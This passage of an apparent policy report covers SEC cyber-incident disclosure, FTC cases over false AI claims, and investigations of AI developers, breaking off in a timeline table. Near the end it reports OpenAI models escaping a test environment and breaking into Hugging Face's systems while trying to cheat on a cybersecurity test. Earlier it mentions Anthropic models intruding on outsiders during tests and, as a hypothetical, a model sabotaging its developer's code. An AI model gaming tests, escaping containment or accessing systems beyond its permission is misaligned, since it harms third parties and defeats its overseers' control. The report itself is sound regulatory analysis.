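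Of the first 26 companies Debevoise tracked, seven reported a material impact in their original filing and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 used a form for material incidents without ever identifying a material impact. Their filings may still be consistent, because an incident can matter to investors before its cost is clear or because of its effect on the company's reputation. Nobody knows how many material incidents went unreported. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings in the first year than the number of attacks might suggest.

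### How much the reports revealed

Bloomberg Law found that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the minimum detail. Greenberg Traurig saw some improvement later, as companies wrote more about the affected systems and stolen data, particularly in filings under Item 1.05.

AT&T's filings show how much an event report can add to a risk factor. In its February 2024 annual report, the company warned that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect on our operations" and listed common kinds of attack. In July it reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had copied records of customers' calls and texts from its workspace on another company's cloud platform between 14 and 25 April. AT&T did not name the platform or say how the hackers got in. In June, the security firm Mandiant had explained that attackers were using stolen passwords to enter accounts held by customers of the cloud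 provider Snowflake that lacked multi-factor authentication.

Early reports can also be wrong. UnitedHealth reported on 21 February 2024 that a "suspected nation-state associated" attacker had entered systems at Change Healthcare, its payments subsidiary. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware group. The public learned the technical cause, a remote access portal without multi-factor authentication, when UnitedHealth's chief executive testified to Congress that May.

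edgar.tools, a data vendor, analysed 71 filings under Item 1.05. Companies reported disrupted operations in 68% of them but named a specific attacker in only one. The vendor also compared risk factors from before and after 40 of the incidents. The company had made substantive changes in every case, and in 88% it referred to the incident itself. After AI incidents, by contrast, companies made such specific revisions to an existing warning less than 3% of the time, as Allmendinger and colleagues found.

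Companies had already judged most of the cyberattacks serious enough for a special report, while many of the AI incidents were minor, so the two groups aren't equivalent. But the event report probably explains part of the difference, because it also improves the company's next annual filing. A company that has told the SEC about an attack can hardly keep describing attacks as a mere possibility.

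### The annual description of security

The rule also created Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which covers annual reports. Companies must describe how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, who on the board and in management is responsible, and whether such risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. They don't have to disclose known weaknesses, security test results or the number of attacks they suffered.

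Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 3,440 of these sections from 2024, the first year. The sections averaged 739 words. Summaries by a language model were 59% shorter on average, which suggests a good deal of padding. About 5% of the words in the original sections were names, numbers, dates or similar particulars, though this count, like the one for risk factors, can miss technical substance.

Companies that had suffered earlier attacks or had known material weaknesses in their IT controls did not write longer or more specific sections than others, after controlling for size, industry and other factors. Companies facing more litigation risk wrote shorter and less specific sections, and companies' sections tended to resemble those of their competitors. Readers therefore can't tell from the level of detail which companies have been attacked or have weak IT controls.

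The researchers found that the new sections had minimal effects on share prices, discussions in earnings calls and downloads of the filings. Investors may already have known the important facts from event reports, or they may have found nothing useful in the sections. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Four industry experts interviewed for the study favoured the second, describing the sections as written for compliance, though they thought preparing them helped companies organise their own oversight.

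Investors responded more strongly to event reports. edgar.tools found that share prices fell in the five trading days after 41 of 61 Item 1.05 filings, and the median change was −2.4%. In an earlier comparison, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that prices dropped more sharply, and then recovered more strongly, when a company disclosed a breach in an 8-K than when the news came out another way. This suggests that an AI rule requiring companies to report what went wrong would tell investors more than one requiring them to describe how they manage risk.

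### The 2024 penalties and SolarWinds

The SEC's best-known penalties for cybersecurity disclosure concerned older attacks and relied on the general rules against misleading investors, not on Item 1.05. In October 2024, four technology companies settled charges over how they had described intrusions linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, whose network software they used. Unisys paid $4 million and Avaya paid $1 million. RiskTemplate's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026) lists penalties of $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast.

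Unisys had described cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Check Point had described its risks in generic terms. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed their intrusions but played them down. Avaya, for example, mentioned a limited number of stolen emails but left out at least 145 files that the hackers had accessed in its cloud storage. That December the SEC also settled with Flagstar, a bank, over misleading statements about a 2021 breach.

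The public learned much of this detail from the SEC's orders, at least three years after the attacks. Two of the five commissioners objected to the October cases, arguing that the missing details would not have mattered to investors and that companies would respond by reporting trivial incidents. Unisys's penalty was about 0.2% of its annual revenue, so it was mainly a warning to other companies.

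The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. It sued the company and its head of information security in late 2023. Freshfields suggests that fear of similar cases led companies to overuse Item 1.05 a few months later. The judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the 8-K in which SolarWinds first announced the attack. He took into account that the company was still early in its investigation. The surviving claims concerned a statement about security practices on the company's website, and the SEC eventually dropped them without obtaining a penalty. A company that reports an incident quickly but incompletely therefore has some protection, at least if other courts take the same approach.

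### The campaign to repeal the rule

In May 2025 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance* argues that public reports conflict with confidential reporting to other agencies, that companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones, and that criminals use the rule for extortion. The extortion problem is real. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that one of its victims, MeridianLink, had failed to report the group's attack.

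In April 2026, the same associations also asked the SEC to abolish Item 106. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) says companies' descriptions have become too similar to help investors, which fits the research. It also says the descriptions give attackers a roadmap. Text that would fit most companies can't reveal much about any one of them, although naming the officers in charge of security could help someone impersonate those officers.

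The rule was still in force in June 2026, when Pape covered the banks' campaign against it (*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, 2026). The SEC's November proposal on executive pay concerns Item 402, a different part of Regulation S-K (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). As of early December 2026, both cybersecurity items stand as the SEC adopted them.

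### If someone steals a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

If a thief copied the weights of a listed developer's best model from a rented data centre, this would clearly be a cybersecurity incident, because the thief had no authorisation and the company's information was no longer confidential. The company might also have to decide quickly whether the theft was material. Jenner & Block cites the SEC's example of stolen "crown jewels" information, where a company may know enough to judge the incident material before it has all the facts. Anthropic, whose business depends on its models, would find it hard to call such a theft immaterial. Alphabet could more easily argue that it was immaterial, and Meta would lose nothing if someone copied a model whose weights it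 had already published.

The filing would have to cover what the thief took, when, and the likely effect on the business. It would have to explain what the thief could now do with the model only to the extent that this affected the company. It might therefore leave out what the public would most want to know, which is whether the thief could remove the safeguards against helping with weapons. If a foreign government were behind the theft, the Attorney General might delay the report. If the victim were a private company such as OpenAI, Item 1.05 would not apply.

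### If a model is dangerous without a breach

Suppose a listed developer's chatbot gives a customer working instructions for making a nerve agent. Item 1.05 would not require a report, even if the customer used the instructions to kill people. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* explains that the definition of a cybersecurity incident requires an event that "jeopardizes" the company's own systems or information, and the chatbot's answer leaves those intact. A lawyer could argue that the customer's use was unauthorised because it violated the terms of service, but that alone would not meet the definition. The company could announce the event voluntarily under Item 8.01, or address it in its next periodic report if the consequences for the business were material.

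Other cases are closer to the line:

| Event | Threat to the company's own systems or data? | Report under Item 1.05? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | Yes, if material |
| Hackers talk an AI assistant into handing over users' accounts | Yes | Yes, if material |
| A model secretly plants flaws in its developer's code | Yes | Probably, if material |
| A model under test breaks into outsiders' systems | Usually not | Probably not |
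| A chatbot gives a customer instructions for a weapon | No | No |

The hackers who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant in April 2026 gained unauthorised access to data on Meta's systems. That fits the definition, although the incident was probably too small to be material to Meta. A model that sabotages its developer's code could also qualify, without any outside attacker. The definition doesn't specify who or what must cause the unauthorised occurrence, and when the SEC adopted the rule, it said that accidents can count, such as a company exposing customer data by mistake.

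The rule would probably not have covered the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests, even if the company had already been listed. The models entered other organisations' systems, so those organisations would have had to assess the damage, if they were listed and knew about the intrusions.

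## How the SEC and FTC police false claims about AI

Even when a company has no duty to report an AI failure, it has often made claims about the product in advertisements, sales pitches or investor presentations. The FTC and the SEC can check those claims against the evidence. If they conclude that a claim was false, they publish what the company said and what they found in a complaint or an order. Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and some of these cases have made precise facts about AI systems public.

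### What makes a claim deceptive

The FTC's test for deception dates from a policy statement of 1983. It has three parts, which Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out, or engages in a practice.
2. This is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

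The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out. It doesn't have to prove intent either. Materiality here depends on the buyer's decision, not on the seller's size, so a fault too small for Alphabet's annual report can still be material to someone choosing a product.

A company must also have evidence for an objective claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. If a company advertises a level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", it must have that proof. Otherwise the FTC decides how much evidence was reasonable by considering the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts would expect. The invented carmaker would break this rule if it advertised software that "handles roadworks in any weather" without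 having tested it, even if the claim later turned out to be true.

How much testing an AI claim needs is less settled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the evidence to include information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

Most of these cases end in a settlement. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, so a complaint contains allegations that no court has tested. A final consent order has the force of law, and in 2025 each violation could cost a company up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

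### Where Workado's 98% came from

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces that figure to its source.

Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text, but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also told customers that the tool could recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had not trained it on text from any of them.

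The students had also tested the model on other kinds of writing and published the results. On a mix of non-academic human and AI texts, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written ones. The FTC mixed up the two figures in its press release, which gave the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53% and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss.

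That comparison is probably unfair to the model. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, accuracy is the average of the model's success on each kind. Write *x* for the share of human texts it classified correctly:

$$74.5\% = \frac{53.2\% + x}{2}, \qquad x = 95.8\%$$

On that assumption, the model missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, while a coin toss would have flagged half of them. The complaint opens with a student wrongly accused of cheating but doesn't include a rate for that error. Workado's claim was still far from the truth, but a reader who relied on the press release would misunderstand how the tool fails.

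Even so, the complaint answers more of the five questions about a technical risk than almost any securities filing, because it identifies the exact model, how it failed, under what conditions and how often. Under the settlement, Workado can't make claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says that within a day of making such a claim, Workado must also post a description of its evidence on any of its web pages about the product, though it can avoid this duty by making no such claims.

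### A missed knife and a hundred better algorithms

Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners meant to detect weapons. When the FTC announced its case in November 2024, the scanners were in more than 800 schools. Evolv had advertised that they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials responded by making the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

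The main weakness of Evolv's scanner is that making it more sensitive catches more knives but also stops more laptops and water bottles, so a school has to choose between missed weapons and false alarms. Evolv had advertised that schools could avoid both. But the FTC's announcement doesn't give an overall rate for missed weapons, so a school still couldn't work out how much protection it was buying.

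IntelliVision, which made facial recognition software for home security systems, claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* describes how the FTC checked these claims against public test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory to which IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm. The software was not among the hundred best that NIST had tested. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, wrote that the software's error rates also differed substantially between groups. IntelliVision had also claimed to train on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

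In the Workado and IntelliVision cases, the most damaging numbers were already public. The FTC connected them to a product and an advertisement, which customers could hardly have done. A Workado subscriber, for example, had no obvious way to know that the tool was a Norwegian thesis project. When only the company has tested its system, the FTC has to demand documents to get the results.

DoNotPay's case revealed much less. The company sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged in 2024 that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. That allegation was enough for a substantiation case, but the FTC had no error rate to publish because the company hadn't measured how often its legal documents were wrong.

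### The Rytr reversal

The FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, concerned what customers might do with the product. Rytr could write detailed customer reviews from very little input, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers and that offering the review feature was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering it.

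Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December 2025 that the FTC had set the order aside. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the FTC to review its past orders for undue burdens on innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission also concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation.

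They recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception: it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr fitted none of them, since its tool could also draft honest reviews, and the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false one. The unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint had shown no injury. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

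This reasoning applies to AI systems that are easy to misuse, such as a chatbot that writes attack code for anyone who rephrases a refused request. The chatbot has many legitimate uses, so it would be hard to call inherently deceptive. The FTC would need evidence that the developer knew, or had reason to know, of a customer's plans, or, for an unfairness case, evidence of actual or likely injury. The developer's position would be weaker if it had advertised that its safeguards stop such requests.

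### The SEC's cases about missing AI

The SEC uses the same approach to protect investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it fed data on their spending and social media use into a machine learning model that picked investments. According to the SEC, it had no such model. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but continued to make similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't produce documents to support the claim. An SEC rule gives advisers a duty much like substantiation. They must have a reasonable basis for believing they can back up factual claims in their advertising.

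Presto Automation, a listed company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It claimed the system eliminated the need for human order takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had required human help, and that Presto had not disclosed its early reliance on another company's speech recognition.

That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand. Nate was a private company and filed no annual report, so a fraud case was one of the few ways federal securities law could have exposed its technology.

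In all four cases, the SEC mainly found that the AI was missing, unproven or much less capable than the company claimed. That matters to investors, but the cases reveal little about how working systems fail. Presto's case reveals the most, because it shows that the software could not handle most orders without human help.

### How many cases concern safety

In its newest AI case, the FTC announced settlements on 21 May 2026 with CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had told small businesses that AI would pick out relevant conversations from smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that no such tool existed, that nobody had recorded any conversations, and that the firms had been reselling email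 lists bought from data brokers.

DLA Piper counts this as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so lawyers evidently disagree about which cases count as AI-washing. In a January 2025 post, the FTC (2025) distinguished deceptive claims that cost people money from those that put users at risk of harm.

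Cases about promised earnings were prominent early on. Three of the five cases in Operation AI Comply, the FTC's 2024 enforcement sweep, involved firms that promised customers a large income from online shops supposedly run with AI. The table classifies the other cases described here.

| Case | What the claim or charge concerned | Most specific technical finding | Payment in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
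| Workado (FTC) | Capability | Model, training data and test results | None |
| Evolv (FTC) | Capability of a safety product | One missed knife and a 50% false alarm rate | None |
| IntelliVision (FTC) | Capability and bias | Ranking, unequal error rates, size of training set | None |
| DoNotPay (FTC) | Capability | No comparison with a human lawyer | $193,000 |
| Rytr (FTC) | Misuse by customers | Volume of reviews that some users generated | None; order set aside |
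| CMG and two partners (FTC) | Capability | The tool did not exist | $930,000 in total |
| Delphia (SEC) | Capability | No model using clients' data | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC) | Capability | No support for its claims about AI | $175,000 |
| Presto (SEC) | Capability | Most orders needed human help | None |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors) | Capability | Automation rate of effectively zero | Charged without a settlement |

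Eight of the ten cases concern only capability, if Evolv counts as a capability case. The one case from 2026 is in the same group, so it adds nothing on earnings or safety. Evolv's claims did affect people's safety, as did those of NGL, an anonymous messaging app. The FTC alleged in 2024 that NGL had falsely claimed its AI filtered out cyberbullying. FTC (2025) lists that action as part of the agency's work on AI. Both companies sold AI as protection against other people. None of the cases tested a developer's assurance that its own general-purpose model was safe to use.

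The payments are small partly because the FTC's powers are limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its quickest way of getting refunds. DLA Piper notes that without a settlement in the CMG case, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court to recover money.

### The July 2026 statement on accuracy

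On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend deception law well beyond advertisements like Workado's. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on the proposal (FTC, 2026).

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC reads AI companies' marketing as a promise, partly explicit and partly implied, that a system will try to give users what they ask for as faithfully and accurately as it can. A company may therefore deceive users if it secretly trains the system to pursue another objective. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it regards as "historical injustices". Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists other changes that could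 cause concern, including those made under political or public pressure.

However, the FTC does not regard a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true, as deceptive in itself if it results from the limits of the technology. A company may still break the law if it misrepresents how often its model hallucinates. The proposal therefore gives a company a reason to measure its error rate only if it wants to make a claim about that rate.

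A company could avoid liability by telling users the truth about its aims. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a short summary of the proposal, the company would need to make clear that it was "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Arnold & Porter warns that a sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing obscures, might not be enough. The firm adds that it is unclear how often a company must repeat the notice, or whether it could simply state that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

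Such notices could give the public a new kind of technical information. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether they adequately explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy. Few disclosures required by the SEC or NHTSA would cover a model's training objectives.

Three digital rights groups make the most detailed objection (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). They argue that there is no unaltered model for a developer to distort. A language model first learns statistical patterns in text and is of little use until developers train it further, partly by having people choose between answers. Each stage involves human judgement. A medical classifier can be accurate because each patient either has the disease or doesn't, but the groups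 consider the idea of accuracy incoherent when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole.

They also argue that the First Amendment protects these judgements as speech, and compare the proposal to a federal rule requiring newspapers to print a disclaimer if they put ideology ahead of accuracy. They warn that a future commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

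The technical objection is strong against judging a model's overall accuracy but weaker against policing false statements about its training. If a developer denied training a model to favour its own products and internal records showed otherwise, the FTC wouldn't need to define truth to prove deception. The groups accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, likewise treats the Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision and DoNotPay cases as consistent with decades of FTC practice.

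The proposal relies much more on promises that the FTC infers from marketing in general. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, asks what standard of truth would apply. A model could count as accurate because it faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or because its developers chose data that reflect reality. For a hiring tool trained on biased decisions, these two standards could require opposite designs. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that removing bias deceives consumers.

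Some critics shared part of the FTC's concern. In *Public Comment re*, a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) credited the agency with drawing attention to the free speech problems of state AI laws. The FTC's statement was still a proposal when comments closed on 31 July, and it has no effect unless the commissioners adopt a final version. Even then, it would only give their interpretation of Section 5, and a court could disagree.

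### The states' case against OpenAI

State attorneys general are suing over a kind of claim that the federal cases have not addressed, that a chatbot is safe. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI cites what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

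Most states have consumer protection laws modelled on Section 5, and many allow fines for a first violation. States may therefore be able to impose much larger penalties than the FTC could.

A safety claim will be harder to prove false than Workado's accuracy claim. Each text in Workado's tests had a known author, so the company's 98.3% figure could be checked. "Safe" has no agreed threshold, and a product used by so many people will be involved in some tragedies however well its developer designs it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. The states' case will be stronger where they can show that OpenAI's own tests contradicted a checkable statement, such as a description of what the system does when a child mentions suicide.

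If the states win a claim based on a broad promise of safety, developers could respond by publishing measured failure rates or by no longer calling their products safe.

### Whether silence is safe

A company can avoid breaking these rules by claiming less. Workado, for example, would have faced no deception case over its detector's accuracy if it had sold the same product without making any claims about how well it worked.

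The FTC's test for deception, like securities law, covers half-truths, so a company can deceive by leaving something out. Marketing can also imply a promise, so a company that sells a chatbot as a health adviser implies that its advice is reasonably fit for that purpose.

In a 1984 decision about tractors, the FTC explained how it treats a seller's complete silence about a risk. International Harvester had known for years that hot fuel could shoot out of its gasoline tractors if a farmer opened the tank at the wrong time, but it had not adequately warned farmers. The resulting fires caused serious burns and at least one death. The commission held that the silence was not deceptive, because buyers may have no belief about something the seller never mentions, and the list of facts a seller could mention is endless. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers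 could not reasonably avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little.

An AI developer that hides a fault known to injure its users could lose a case on the same grounds. The FTC has already alleged that a company's use of AI was unfair, in its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. But the Rytr order shows that the current commission expects a complaint to establish actual or likely injury. A rare but catastrophic failure, such as the hypothetical one with a 2% chance each year of disrupting hospitals and banks, might not count as "likely" before it happens.

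Supporters of these rules can also argue that penalties make the remaining claims more reliable, and that buyers can then learn something from a seller's silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory in 1981. Suppose that three AI detectors make errors on 2%, 10% and 40% of texts. Without penalties for lying, all three sellers advertise 98% accuracy and buyers learn nothing. If the penalties are large enough, the best seller publishes its true rate, and the second does too so that buyers don't confuse it with the third. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its error rate is high.

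This works only if buyers know that every seller has tested its product, care about the result, and can compare the figures. The first condition often fails for AI products because a seller may never have run the test, as the DoNotPay case shows. The second fails when the harm falls on strangers. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff will ask how often it makes mistakes in their work, but has little reason to ask how often it would help someone else build a weapon, so a developer loses few sales by leaving that figure out.

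## What the FTC can learn by compelling documents, and what becomes public

A developer may have to give the FTC a failure rate that it leaves out of its advertising. The agency uses 6(b) orders to study an industry and civil investigative demands to look for violations. With either, it can obtain test results and internal accounts that never appear in securities filings, but most of this material is confidential by law.

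### How the FTC gets the documents

The commissioners must vote to issue 6(b) orders. Each order requires a company to answer specific questions in writing, often with newly compiled figures. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders about AI investments and partnerships to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The vote was unanimous, and the companies had 45 days to respond, according to ExecutiveGov. 6(b) studies rarely cover more than nine companies, because the FTC would generally need approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions.

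Once the commission has passed a resolution authorising a type of investigation, a single commissioner can sign each civil investigative demand. A resolution from November 2023 covers AI products and services for ten years, so staff don't need a new vote for every AI case. A demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law the conduct might violate, but the recipient doesn't have to be a suspect. The FTC could, for example, demand test results from a laboratory that evaluated someone else's model.

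A company that objects to a demand usually starts by negotiating with FTC staff, who may agree to narrow it. It can then ask the commission to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days. The commission usually publishes both the request and its decision, so making the request may reveal an investigation the public didn't know about.

If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and courts usually agree. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to file reports. It held that a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant, and that even "official curiosity" could justify one. But in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation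 for the group's reporting.

### What the FTC may publish

The FTC generally can't show compelled documents to outsiders without the supplier's consent, and the public can't get them through freedom of information requests. The FTC can share them with Congress and with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, so the eight states suing OpenAI could ask to see what it has collected. These rules don't stop a company from publishing its own records.

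If the FTC brings a case, its complaint can draw on the documents and name the product, as the Workado complaint named the model and its training data. The FTC can't reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information in a published study, so it tends to combine the companies' answers. Its 2024 report on social media and video streaming often describes what "some" or "many" companies did. Readers of such a report can't tell which system has which problem, even if every company answered the FTC precisely. If an investigation ends without a case, the public usually sees none of the evidence.

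The FTC had already sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit found the demand's focus on marketing striking. The FTC asked for every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure of their risks, and any research on what consumers understood. The demand became public because the *Washington Post* obtained and published it.

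| Date | Tool | Recipients | Subject | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Civil investigative demand | OpenAI | Claims about accuracy and risk, among other topics | The questions, through a leak |
| January 2024 | 6(b) orders | Five cloud companies and AI developers | Investments and partnerships | A staff report a year later |
| September 2025 | 6(b) orders | Seven chatbot companies | Effects on children and teenagers | The questions |
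| October 2026 | Civil investigative demands | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | The topics, through an unnamed source |

### The study of companion chatbots

The September 2025 orders went to Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The law firm Mintz (2025) says the vote was again unanimous. The FTC wanted to know how the companies "measure, test and monitor" their chatbots and limit children's use of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) described the subject of the inquiry as the chatbots' negative effects on teenagers and children.

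The orders also asked for figures that companies rarely publish. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, these include monthly revenue and profit by users' age group, numbers of daily and monthly users, and how often and how long people chat. Much of this is commercial information, but it could help show how common a harm is. A lawsuit can describe one child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, but to estimate the rate of such cases, researchers would also need to know how many children use the product and for how long.

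The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings from its study of 2025's chatbots so far. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, doesn't mention any when covering the agency's later demands to OpenAI, though that is only weak evidence. The FTC has no deadline for reporting on a study. Its study of AI partnerships took a year, and its study of social media took nearly four. If the chatbot report also takes four years, the companies will probably have replaced the products it describes many times.

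### When the 2026 investigation began

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. According to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), a spokesperson declined to say more. The agency didn't publish a starting date, and press accounts differ:

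- The Associated Press cited a *New York Post* report that the investigation had been under way for months.
- Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that it had been under way for weeks and predated OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, dated it to "earlier this year", before the OpenAI incident.
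- CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dated it to the summer.

These accounts are compatible if the FTC started its investigation in June or the first weeks of July. But in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official says only that Ferguson, the chair, had concerns about the companies before the incident, and that the incident made the matter more urgent. Ferguson could have had those concerns for some time before staff formally opened an investigation.

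The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but the details come from a single unnamed source, who told Curi that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. Reuters had already named METR, the non-profit evaluator, as one of the intended recipients.

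OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no public statement from Anthropic in the coverage it reviewed on 17 October. Little else about the investigation is public.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The clearest accounts of the order of events are the companies' own statements, mainly Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement (2026), and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises its technical report.

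| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model break its restrictions | That team; the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–12 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, whose own monitoring caught the intrusion |
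| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected it to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
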